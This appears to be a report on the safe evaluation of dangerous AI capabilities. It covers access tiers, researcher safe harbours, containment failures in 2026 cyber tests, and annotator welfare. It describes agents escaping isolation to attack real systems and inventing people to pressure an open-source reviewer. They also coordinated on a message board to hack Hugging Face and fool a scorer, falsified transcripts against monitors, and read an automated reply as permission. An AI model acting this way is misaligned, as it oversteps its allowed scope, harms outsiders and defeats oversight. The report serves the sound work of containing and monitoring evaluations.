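One model can reach users in several versions with different safeguards. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but Fable has extra classifiers and Anthropic did not release Mythos to the public. Independent testers could examine only Fable, so their scores measure the public product and provide little evidence about the underlying model's knowledge of biology.

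OpenAI has similar tiers. In August 2026, it reorganised Daybreak, its programme for giving approved cybersecurity workers fewer restrictions. Daybreak Blue offers the GPT-5.6 Sol model without the system-level filters, and Daybreak Red offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports how often each version responded to a set of advanced requests, such as chaining several software flaws into one attack:

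| Version | Requests answered |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference to these requests, because the model itself still refused them. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* confirms that Sol declines some requests even without system-level filters. A report therefore has to cover both the filter settings and the model's own refusals. The figures come from OpenAI's internal test and count responses, so they don't show how many of the answers would have worked.

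The public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level in OpenAI's scale of cyber risk. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a group of testers would get access to the advanced functions first, and Daybreak Blue members later. Before the release, AISI tested a version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Because the public version refuses requests that AISI's version could answer, a low cyber score for the first and a high one for the second could both be correct.

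The right version to test depends on the purpose. The public version shows what customers get and how well the safeguards work. The version without classifiers comes closer to showing what someone could do with the model if the safeguards failed. But OpenAI also trained Astra itself to refuse harmful cyber requests, so that test may still understate the model's ability.

A usable report therefore gives the exact model, the access tier, the state of the classifiers and the date. The date matters because a provider can adjust its classifiers at any time without renaming the model. Evaluators should also log the settings of each request, because an approved account doesn't guarantee the access tier. For one model, OpenAI notes that a request from a Daybreak account gets the standard safeguards if it leaves out the programme's setting.

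### The rules evaluators work under

Providers' usage policies forbid certain uses of their models, such as making malware or weapons, and a test item about these can look like a violation. The provider may suspend an account that keeps sending such requests. That would stop the whole evaluation, including the harmless items, and the evaluator might lose access to the model for other work. Some restrictions protect the provider's business. Anthropic's commercial terms restrict the use of its models to develop competing ones, and a classifier enforces this.

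Data retention rules can prevent a test altogether. Anyone who used Fable 5 had to let Anthropic keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzles, declined to run its verified evaluation because it would not let its private test set be retained. Providers have a reason to keep such data, since it lets them investigate misuse they missed at first.

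Trusted-access programmes such as Daybreak partly solve the problem by lowering safeguards for people the provider has approved. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use, and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. These criteria suit a company that defends networks but are a less obvious fit for an academic who wants to publish a critical comparison of several providers' models. The provider also decides who gets access, even when its own models are being tested.

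Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed a different arrangement in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). They argued that the threat of lawsuits and account suspensions discourages independent safety research, and that companies' own access programmes can favour researchers they like. They asked companies to offer a legal and a technical safe harbour. Under the first, a company promises not to sue researchers who test its systems in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. Under the second, it also protects their accounts from suspension. To keep out criminals posing as researchers, it could let universities or other trusted bodies vouch for applicants. It could also offer an appeal to anyone whose account it suspends by mistake.

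Hundreds of people signed an open letter in support, but the legal position has changed little. In October 2024, on the US Copyright Office's advice, the Librarian of Congress declined to exempt research on the trustworthiness of generative AI from the federal ban on breaking digital locks. The Office reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption would not change.

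In 2025, Longpre and other researchers extended the proposal in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They recommended a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, disclosure programmes that protect the people who report them, and a central body to pass reports to every affected provider. In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a safe-harbour statement for AI research, which binds only the companies that adopt it.

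An independent evaluator of a dangerous ability may need both trusted access and a safe harbour, because they solve different problems. A safe harbour would let researchers test a public model without fear of a lawsuit or a lost account, but the classifiers would still block the same items. Trusted access can recover some of the missing answers, but only for researchers whom the provider accepts.

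## What precautions do tests of dangerous agent abilities need?

Evaluators of agents have to protect live targets, meaning real people, organisations and systems outside the test environment. When a model only answers dangerous questions, the evaluator can lock away or delete the text it produces. But an agent can also take actions, and if it breaks into a real company's server during a test, deleting the log doesn't undo the break-in.

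The accidents of 2026 happened in tests of hacking ability. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the agent is given a fictional scenario and has to find secret information (the flag) on another machine. A cyber range is a larger exercise in which the agent has to break into a whole simulated network. Evaluators let the agent choose its own method because they want to learn which methods it can find. They also usually switch off the classifiers that would block such work in a public product. The agent is then instructed to attack with fewer safeguards than any customer's version has, so safety depends almost entirely on the test environment containing it.

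### Three ways out

The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes an evaluation that compared two cyber ranges using seven models and 122 runs. Staff deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 actions on the live internet that the test did not permit. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (about one in five), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs.

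In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who reviews changes. The reviewer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers leaving a test machine. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes, and within about an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines. However, some of the activity had started three days before the alert.

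A mistake in setting up tests let Anthropic's agents reach real systems. After OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own on 21 July, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three cases across six runs, all in test environments from Irregular, a company that tests models for several developers. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Claude treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise.

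In four of the six runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's web address. Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from that company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran before the public registry removed it about an hour later. In the sixth run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into one company's application.

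The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that the targets were real and carried on. Mythos 5 considered the possibility, then reasoned its way back to the conclusion that everything was simulated. The research model, the newest of the three, stopped. Anthropic sees a possible improvement but says three uncontrolled cases can't establish one.

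A fourth case, which the first search had missed, surfaced in August while Anthropic was collecting material for an outside review by METR, according to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude read the 9.2 million that a filter had picked out for signs of internet access, and Anthropic found no further case of similar or worse severity.

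Irregular's environment caused problems for other developers too. In an account of outside tests, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that Irregular told it on 29 July that an OpenAI model had attacked a real website whose address matched a fictional target's name. Irregular had also reported related incidents with other laboratories' models in the same environment. A supplier that serves several developers can expose all of them to the same wrong network setting, and none of them sees the others' logs.

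OpenAI meant to isolate its agents from the internet and from one another while they worked on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents turn known software flaws into working attacks. The agents got past both barriers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data.

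METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Many had tasks that nobody could solve, so they looked for a way to fool the scorer. They believed the scorer would check how they had obtained each flag, but OpenAI's version did not, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

METR's account is the best independent evidence on any of these incidents, but it has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts to review. They used AI agents for most of them, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the account. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000, ten times the cost of the HAL leaderboard's evaluation of agents.

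| Evaluator | How agents reached the internet | First known action on a live target | Evaluator noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Access allowed on purpose | 25 July | 28 July |
| Anthropic, with Irregular | Misconfigured environment | April | 23 July |
| OpenAI | Failure of isolation | 9 July | 19 July |

### What three cases in 141,000 runs can predict

Three cases in 141,006 runs is a rate of about 21 per million. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 4 to 62 per million.

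However, the runs were not independent, because the cases share a cause. Suppose, for illustration, that the wrong setting affected 1,000 of the 141,006 runs. The rate would be 3 in 1,000 among those runs and zero among the rest. A forecast of 21 cases in a million runs would then be wrong whether all of those runs had the fault (about 3,000 cases) or none did (no cases).

The rate also depends heavily on what one counts. Counting the six runs instead of the three cases doubles it to 43 per million. Dividing all four known cases by the 481 million transcripts of the wider search gives less than 0.01 per million. AISI's 10 runs out of 122 equal 82,000 per million. Those runs were not independent either, because some agents used accounts that earlier agents had left behind.

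A more useful calculation for planning separates the fault from the runs:

expected cases = chance of a fault × runs before someone notices × cases per faulty run

If there is a 1% chance of a fault and faulty runs produce 3 cases per 1,000, an evaluator who does 100,000 runs before looking at the logs should expect 0.01 × 100,000 × 0.003 = 3 cases. This is the average of a 99% chance of no cases and a 1% chance of about 300. If the evaluator checks the logs after the first 1,000 runs, the average falls to 0.03 cases and the bad outcome to about three. Checking the isolation beforehand lowers the chance of a fault, live monitoring reduces the number of runs before someone notices, and clear instructions may lower the number of cases per faulty run.

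### Before the run

An evaluator can leave out a dangerous test if no decision depends on its result, or if a safer test would answer the same question. Someone who wants to know how a public product behaves, for example, can leave its safeguards on. OpenAI built a test after the incident and found that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's ordinary software and instructions. AISI used to grant internet access by default in its cyber ranges, but it now requires a reason for access in each test.

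The choice of tasks also matters. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. It is better to confirm that each task has a solution, which AISI has added checks for, than to drop every unsolved task, because those are the tasks that reveal a new ability. However, some of AISI's agents went out of bounds even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

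An evaluator who goes ahead should use simulated targets with names that cannot belong to anyone. The internet's naming authorities reserve a few domain endings, such as ".test", for this purpose. A fictional company with such an address would have avoided the coincidence of names that led Opus 4.7 to a real business, but the connection would still have been open.

Next, someone who did not build the environment should try to get out of it. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the live connection, and Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped reveal it. Each change to the environment requires another check, because one new setting can invalidate the previous result.

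Outside help does not prevent every mistake. AISI built its newest range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a router setting let the models reach protected internal systems too early. This time AISI had switched off the internet for every run, according to its statement quoted in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The error made the test easier than intended but put no outsider at risk.

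Checks can find wrong settings but are much less likely to find unknown flaws. OpenAI had also tested its isolation, but the agents exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities in a shared service for installing software. Evaluators should therefore treat any service that agents can reach, and that can itself reach the internet, as part of the boundary containing the agents. OpenAI is now building its controls so that compromising one component is not enough to let an agent out. Where agents need only a known set of tools, evaluators can copy these into the environment before the run and keep it disconnected from the internet.

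Credentials need limits for the same reason. Each agent should have its own account, with few permissions and an early expiry date, and the evaluator should delete whatever the agent leaves behind before the next run. In AISI's test, one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents followed them. GPT-5.6 Sol also picked up a credential that another developer's model had left in public view.

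The prompt should then state what the agent may and may not touch. Anthropic's prompts set no limit on where Claude could look for the flag. AISI's prompt listed the permitted networks and several forbidden systems but didn't cover how agents could use the internet. Anthropic thinks a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet altogether. The statement also has to be true. Telling an agent that it has no internet access, when nobody has checked, gives it a reason to treat a real server as simulated. Clear instructions take little effort to write, but an agent can ignore them, so they can't replace a closed connection.

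### During the run

AISI learned of its incident from general security monitoring and had no monitoring of the evaluation itself. It is now adding monitoring that can flag or block a forbidden action as it happens.

OpenAI already had monitors that read an agent's written reasoning for signs of trouble. They covered many training runs and most internal programming work, but not these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident.

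A monitor that relies only on the agent's own transcript could also be misled if the agent falsifies it. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale, in preparation for fooling the scorer. Evaluators can compare the transcript with a record of network traffic that the agents can't edit.

An alert helps only if someone acts on it. On 27 June, a monitoring tool warned OpenAI of suspicious activity. Staff traced it to agents using a message board to move through the network but decided that the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Another team had noticed similar behaviour in late May. In early July, OpenAI repaired the affected service after an outage and restarted its tests, but those in charge of the repair did not know how significant the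 message board was. By 8 July, agents had built a new one.

With written stop conditions, the person on call doesn't have to judge when to stop a run. A run might stop automatically if an agent contacts an address outside the permitted list, opens an account with an outside service or exchanges messages with another agent. The evaluator should also name the people who can stop a run and those who can approve its restart.

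For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Even that quick a response leaves agents time to do a lot. The agents on the message board sent an average of about 280 messages and files every half hour, and far more at the peak. In the long term, OpenAI aims to shut down severe cases automatically.

Agents need a way to stop as well. OpenAI's agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible, and those that reasoned longest tended to try riskier methods. OpenAI is training its models to report a broken task or ask for clarification. Evaluators can support this by giving full credit to agents that correctly identify an unsolvable task.

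### After the run

Anthropic could discover in July what a model had done in April because it had kept the transcripts. METR wants outside investigators to have complete transcripts, access to the models involved and interviews with staff, as The Decoder reports. They also need a way to recreate the test environment, so the evaluator should save its configuration along with the transcripts. (These logs can contain working attacks, so they need the same protection as other hazardous text.)

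The people affected need to hear about an incident quickly, because they can't change a stolen password or look for copied data until they know. Anthropic found its first three cases by 24 July and contacted the organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach had not noticed the incidents. Before publishing its report, AISI told GitHub, which hosts the open-source project, and they worked together to remove what the agents had left there. Hugging Face had detected and announced a break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked the break-in to its agents.

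Evaluators also have to tell developers about incidents involving their models. AISI discovered its incident on 28 July and informed OpenAI six days later, on 3 August, which is a long delay if other laboratories are testing the same model under similar conditions.

An agent may find vulnerabilities that need reporting even when it stays where it should. In one test, GPT-6 Astra found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities, which OpenAI was disclosing to the software's maintainers. Evaluators who expect such discoveries can prepare the contacts in advance.

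Before the first run, developers and outside testers should agree by contract on scope, internet access, lowered safeguards, isolation, credentials, monitoring, stop conditions and notification. OpenAI said after the July incidents that it would review how it agrees on these terms with its testers. The contract should also name the company that checks the internet connection, since Anthropic and Irregular had each misunderstood their arrangement. A contract can't bind the owners of live targets, who never agreed to take part.

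Public authorities may also ask questions. In August, according to CyberScoop, 15 US state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI asking for more details about the Hugging Face incident, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena.

### How much realism is worth the risk?

AISI had allowed internet access because a real attacker would have it. An agent tested without it may perform worse than it would for a criminal, so the test can understate the danger. A simulation can also look artificial, and a model that detects this may behave differently.

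AISI's pre-release test of GPT-6 Astra without cyber classifiers, published in September 2026, shows that a simulation can reveal dangerous behavior without involving live systems. AISI gave the agent a security task with a limited scope and watched whether it would attack simulated targets outside that scope. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 never completed an out-of-scope attack on the software supply chain, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and Astra in 29.2%. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack on simulated internet targets.

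Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. This suggests that evaluators should refuse such requests by default, or pause the run until a person has read the request.

The two models ranked in the opposite order in OpenAI's own tests. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI as saying that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. The two sets of tests may have differed in their tasks, their instructions or what they counted, so one good result on staying within scope is a weak reason to relax isolation.

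AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its result. A model that behaves well when it suspects a test will look safer in a simulation than it is. But Mythos 5 published its malicious package after concluding that nothing around it was real, and a model like that could look more dangerous in a simulation than on a network it knew to be live. The 29.2% therefore shows that Astra can behave this way, but it is not an estimate of how often it would do so outside a simulation.

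An evaluator who knows that a model sometimes attacks forbidden targets should contain it, whether the true rate is 3% or 30%. Testing on the open internet would give a better estimate of that rate, but each forbidden attack it counted would hit a real target.

Simulations work better for measuring ability, although good ones take a long time to build. The Zero Energy simulation took AISI five months, and AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra then solved it in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 completed attempts. The median successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

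The models did this without internet access, building or repairing their own tools inside the range. That weakens the case for open internet access, at least for the most capable models. Weaker models might depend more on tools that other people have written, so the question remains open for them.

Zero Energy is also less realistic than a company's network because it is small, has no cloud services or real users, and had no security staff to respond to the attack. The NCSC warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. Adding simulated staff and cloud services would address some of these doubts without exposing a live target, but would take more months of work.

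Evaluators can also test models on real products without touching anyone's live system. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, a test suite that sets models against current software and hardware that anyone can buy. An evaluator can run its own copies of such products on a closed network, which keeps the difficulty of real software without putting its users at risk.

### What evaluators changed

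Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It promised broader monitoring and stricter checks on suppliers. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a summary written by AI, also lists organisational changes and a temporary halt in training.

OpenAI paused some of the training of its newest models while it strengthened its research systems. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning in every evaluation where a model at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above uses tools. METR's investigation did not cover these remedies, so the evidence that they work comes from OpenAI.

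Irregular paused the affected evaluations, added safeguards and began writing a guide to running cyber tests securely. Its later assessment of GPT-6 Astra shows that its testing for OpenAI has resumed.

AISI began auditing its earlier evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed. According to its list of posts, it published an update on its security changes on 1 October and, on 23 October, an analysis of why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack. By December it was running its hardest cyber test without internet access. It plans to strengthen the isolation in the next version of Zero Energy, and to start the models both outside and inside the network to measure separately how well they get in and what they do once there.

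## Who bears the burdens of large evaluations?

An evaluator's budget leaves out many of the burdens that a test places on other people. Some people have to read abusive text, and outside researchers who can't afford to run the test have to trust the developer's reported result. Others appear in the test data or encounter an agent being tested online without having agreed to it.

### People who read harmful material

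Most of the evidence on psychological harm concerns content moderators, who review posts for online platforms. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one international company. On a ten-question measure of distress, scored from 0 to 40, 24% were in the moderate-to-severe range, compared with 17% of students in an earlier study. Moderators who saw distressing content daily scored almost 5 points higher than those who saw it less than once a month.

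The high response rate makes it unlikely that only the unhappiest moderators answered. But the moderators were surveyed only once, and they reported how often they saw content they found distressing. Someone who is already unwell may find more content distressing, so the link doesn't prove that exposure caused the distress.

Evaluations also use red-teamers, who try to make a model produce harmful output. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* that this work carries a different risk because red-teamers play the attacker and help create the output they then have to read. The paper cites a virtual reality experiment in which people showed signs of stress while giving electric shocks to a learner they knew was not real.

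There is little direct evidence on red-teamers. *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 67 moderators, data labellers and red-teamers, but only nine were red-teamers. People who spent more hours a week on harmful content slept worse, though nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare on average. In interviews, the researchers found that the better people were at making a model misbehave, the worse they could feel about themselves.

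In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) measured participants' distress before and after a red-teaming session. The participants were 20 students and graduates of South Korea's regional universities, who face prejudice because of where they studied. They spent 45 minutes trying to make chatbots insult people like them, and judged 52 of their 82 attempts successful. Their distress rose with an effect size of 1.08 (researchers usually call 0.8 large), and they thought others saw their group less favorably than they had before the session. Five reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support.

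Yet 14 of the 20 wanted more time, and many felt they were protecting others. The study had no control group, so part of the rise in distress may have come from doing a long and tiring task.

### Which protections work?

Kim and colleagues warned applicants about the content and turned away seven who showed signs of trauma. Participants could stop at any time and still receive the full $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours. Afterwards they rested with a breathing exercise, were debriefed and were offered free counselling. Their distress still rose, and because the study had no comparison group, it is unclear how much worse it would have been without these measures.

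Crowdworkers, who take small tasks through online platforms, often work without such support. Qian, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Worker Discretion Advised*, spoke to 11 crowdworkers, 15 task designers and 3 platform employees. Workers wanted platforms to enforce any option to avoid sensitive tasks, but some feared that filters would leave them with less work. Task designers feared that filters and detailed warnings would leave too few workers for their tasks. Opting out does little to protect workers if they lose a day's pay, so evaluators should offer them harmless work at the same rate.

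In three recent studies, making the material look milder did not improve the mood of the people reviewing it. In *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*, Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 309 people to judge disturbing images in colour, in grey or blurred. Anxiety and negative mood rose by similar amounts in all three groups. In a second study, 365 people chose their own format, and those who chose grey or blurred images fared no better. Both studies used a single short session, so they can't rule out a benefit over months of work. *HateBuffer* (2025) describes a similar experiment in which 80 people moderated hateful comments. Softening the text did not improve mood or fatigue, but it did not reduce accuracy either.

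Counselling has a mixed record too. The moderators in Spence and DeMarco's survey who used their employer's wellbeing service had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, which comes from exposure to other people's suffering, but no less general distress. Those who doubted that the service was confidential were more distressed. All 67 workers in the survey by Zhang and colleagues had access to professional support, but only 48 used it, including five of the nine red-teamers.

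The most promising remedy is to reduce how much harmful material each person reads. Evaluators can drop redundant items, limit daily hours and rotate people onto other work. People should also have confidential support and the right to stop on full pay, because some will still react badly.

### Do LLM annotators remove the harm?

An LLM annotator can read thousands of abusive posts that a person would otherwise have to read. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, gives this as a reason for automating the work. But the models in the study often labelled criticism of immigration policy as hostility to immigrants, and did so with high confidence. The paper therefore recommends that people review flagged comments, especially on topics where humans and models often disagree.

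Other proposals divide the work similarly. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) leaves bulk labelling to a language model and has trained professionals check selected cases. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) reserves human effort for cases that depend on culture, values or unclear intent. According to *Locating Risk* (2025), human workers increasingly receive complex and sensitive material as routine annotation becomes automated, though the paper offers this as background and does not measure it.

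Suppose an evaluation produces 10,000 responses, 1,000 of them distressing. A model grades 9,000 and leaves the other 1,000 to people, and 400 of those are distressing. People then read 400 distressing responses instead of 1,000. But the distressing share of their work rises from 10% to 40%, so anyone who still grades full time sees four times as many per hour. Automation can therefore reduce the total harm while making the remaining jobs worse. An evaluator can prevent this by dividing these responses among more people, each of whom spends fewer hours on them.

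Checking the judge is less of a burden if the evaluator draws responses at random. If a model gives unsafe answers to 1% of harmful requests, a random sample of 200 responses contains about two unsafe answers, though the checker still has to read the 200 harmful requests.

### Researchers who can't pay

The EvalEval Coalition argues in a Hugging Face article that cost has become an "accountability barrier". Comparing six models on PaperBench, with three runs each, would cost more than $150,000, which few academic groups could afford. The coalition reasons that if only the leading developers can afford reliable tests of agents, the companies that build the models will also do most of the checking, unless someone pays for outsiders to do it.

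Falling prices partly weaken this argument, since a university can soon afford to study what last year's best models could do. It can also afford short static tests of new models. But outside checks matter most while a model is new, and thorough tests of the newest models have become more expensive.

Despite the cost, organisations other than developers also test models. HAL is an academic project, AISI is part of the British government, and companies such as Artificial Analysis and Vals AI publish their own results. But a small number of well-funded organisations can't examine every language, profession or risk. Money also doesn't solve every access problem, since a provider's classifiers block the same biology question however well funded the researcher is.

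Providers can give researchers free credits, which cost a provider less than their list price and make many small studies possible. But credits from one provider can't pay for running its rivals' models in a comparison, and they don't cover salaries. A researcher who hopes for more credits also has a reason to avoid offending the provider.

Public funding avoids that dependence. Cottier estimates that thorough testing of new models costs perhaps millions of dollars a year, which most university groups cannot afford but a government can. The best use of public money may be to pay for a few expensive evaluations and publish the full logs where this is safe, so that many researchers can analyse them. Sharing developers' own logs would help less, because outsiders would be limited to the tests the developers chose.

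### When a developer pays for its own test

A developer that pays an outside tester can bias what the public learns about its model, even if the tester falsifies nothing. The developer may choose a lenient tester, limit the test to subjects where its model does well, or keep a bad result confidential. The tester may also word a finding more gently because it hopes for another contract, a conflict of interest that company auditors share.

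Free access creates a milder version of the problem. METR, for example, used OpenAI's models without charge to investigate OpenAI's own agents. Refusing free access might have made the investigation impossible, so it was sensible for METR to accept it and disclose it.

A contract can reduce a tester's conflict of interest by fixing the fee in advance and giving the tester the right to publish, with redactions only for security and personal data. Under a stronger arrangement, developers would pay into a common fund, and an independent body would choose the testers and pay them from it. Developers would still bear the cost, but testers would no longer lose income by reporting unfavorable results.

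### People who never agreed to take part

The volunteer whom AISI's agent pressured to accept malicious code was not a research participant, and nobody had asked for their consent. The Common Rule, the main set of US federal rules on research ethics, requires a review board to approve most government-run or government-funded research on people. Researchers normally need informed consent, though a board can waive it for some low-risk studies. Many universities apply similar rules to all their research.

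Those rules define a human subject as a living person about whom a researcher obtains information by interacting with that person or by using identifiable private information. Much automated evaluation falls outside this definition. For example, a benchmark of public posts usually involves no interaction or private information. A company that tests its own product with its own money may also have no duty to consult a board.

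Annotators can also fall outside ethics review. Kim and colleagues needed approval because they studied their participants' feelings. If a worker reads equally offensive text but reports only whether it breaks a rule, the worker is providing information about the text, so a review board may decide that the worker is not a human subject.

Data protection law covers some of what ethics review misses. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about any identifiable living person, including what that person has posted in public, even if only a program reads it. The evaluator needs a legal basis for using the information, which does not have to be consent, and must use no more personal data than the purpose requires. Information about health, ethnicity, religion or political opinions has extra protection. The law makes some allowances for research if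 there are safeguards.

ADeLe includes a medical question about a 58-year-old man. If he is invented, the GDPR does not apply. If the question came from a real patient's record and contained enough detail to identify him, it would be health data, and the evaluator would need legal grounds to send it to outside providers dozens of times. Removing a name may not be enough to prevent identification, because searching for the exact words of an unusual post can lead to its author.

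The simplest remedy is to use invented people, or to reword real posts until a search no longer finds them. If a test needs the original wording, the evaluator can limit access to the posts and set a date for deleting them. Tests of agents need a review of risks to bystanders even when no law requires one, because ethics boards and data protection law were not designed for programs that contact strangers on their own.

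### Groups whose items disappear

Shortening a benchmark can remove the only items that matter to a small group. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 items are in Swahili. A random sample of 100 contains two of them on average, and has a 13% chance of containing none. If a new model's accuracy in Swahili fell from 70% to 30%, its score on the full benchmark would fall by only 0.8 points, far less than the sampling error of a 100-item test. The shorter test could therefore estimate the overall score well and still miss the serious failure in Swahili.

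Choosing items by how well they separate models can make this worse. If every earlier model did badly in Swahili, a filter that keeps only items of medium difficulty would remove most of the Swahili items.

To prevent this, evaluators can set a minimum number of items for each group and report its score separately. With 100 items, that score has a standard error of at most 5 points. At the answer lengths assumed for ADeLe, 100 more items would cost about $5 on GPT-6 Astra, so cost is a weak reason to leave them out of a static benchmark. It is a stronger reason in agent evaluations, where each task costs far more.

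Benchmarks omit some concerns entirely. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) notes that institutions in richer countries create most red-teaming datasets and that most prompts are in English. In their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other groups report that existing benchmarks were not designed to detect discrimination in areas such as housing, where an AI system might steer homebuyers of different races towards different neighbourhoods. The groups ask NIST to recommend tests for such discrimination, with results for each legally protected group and human review alongside automatic scoring. In its own housing test, NFHA found errors by hand that the automatic scoring had missed.

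People from the affected groups can help write the missing items. Kim and colleagues cite research in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did. But recruiting them as testers means asking them to read a model's insults about their own group, so they need the same limits, pay and support as any other annotator.
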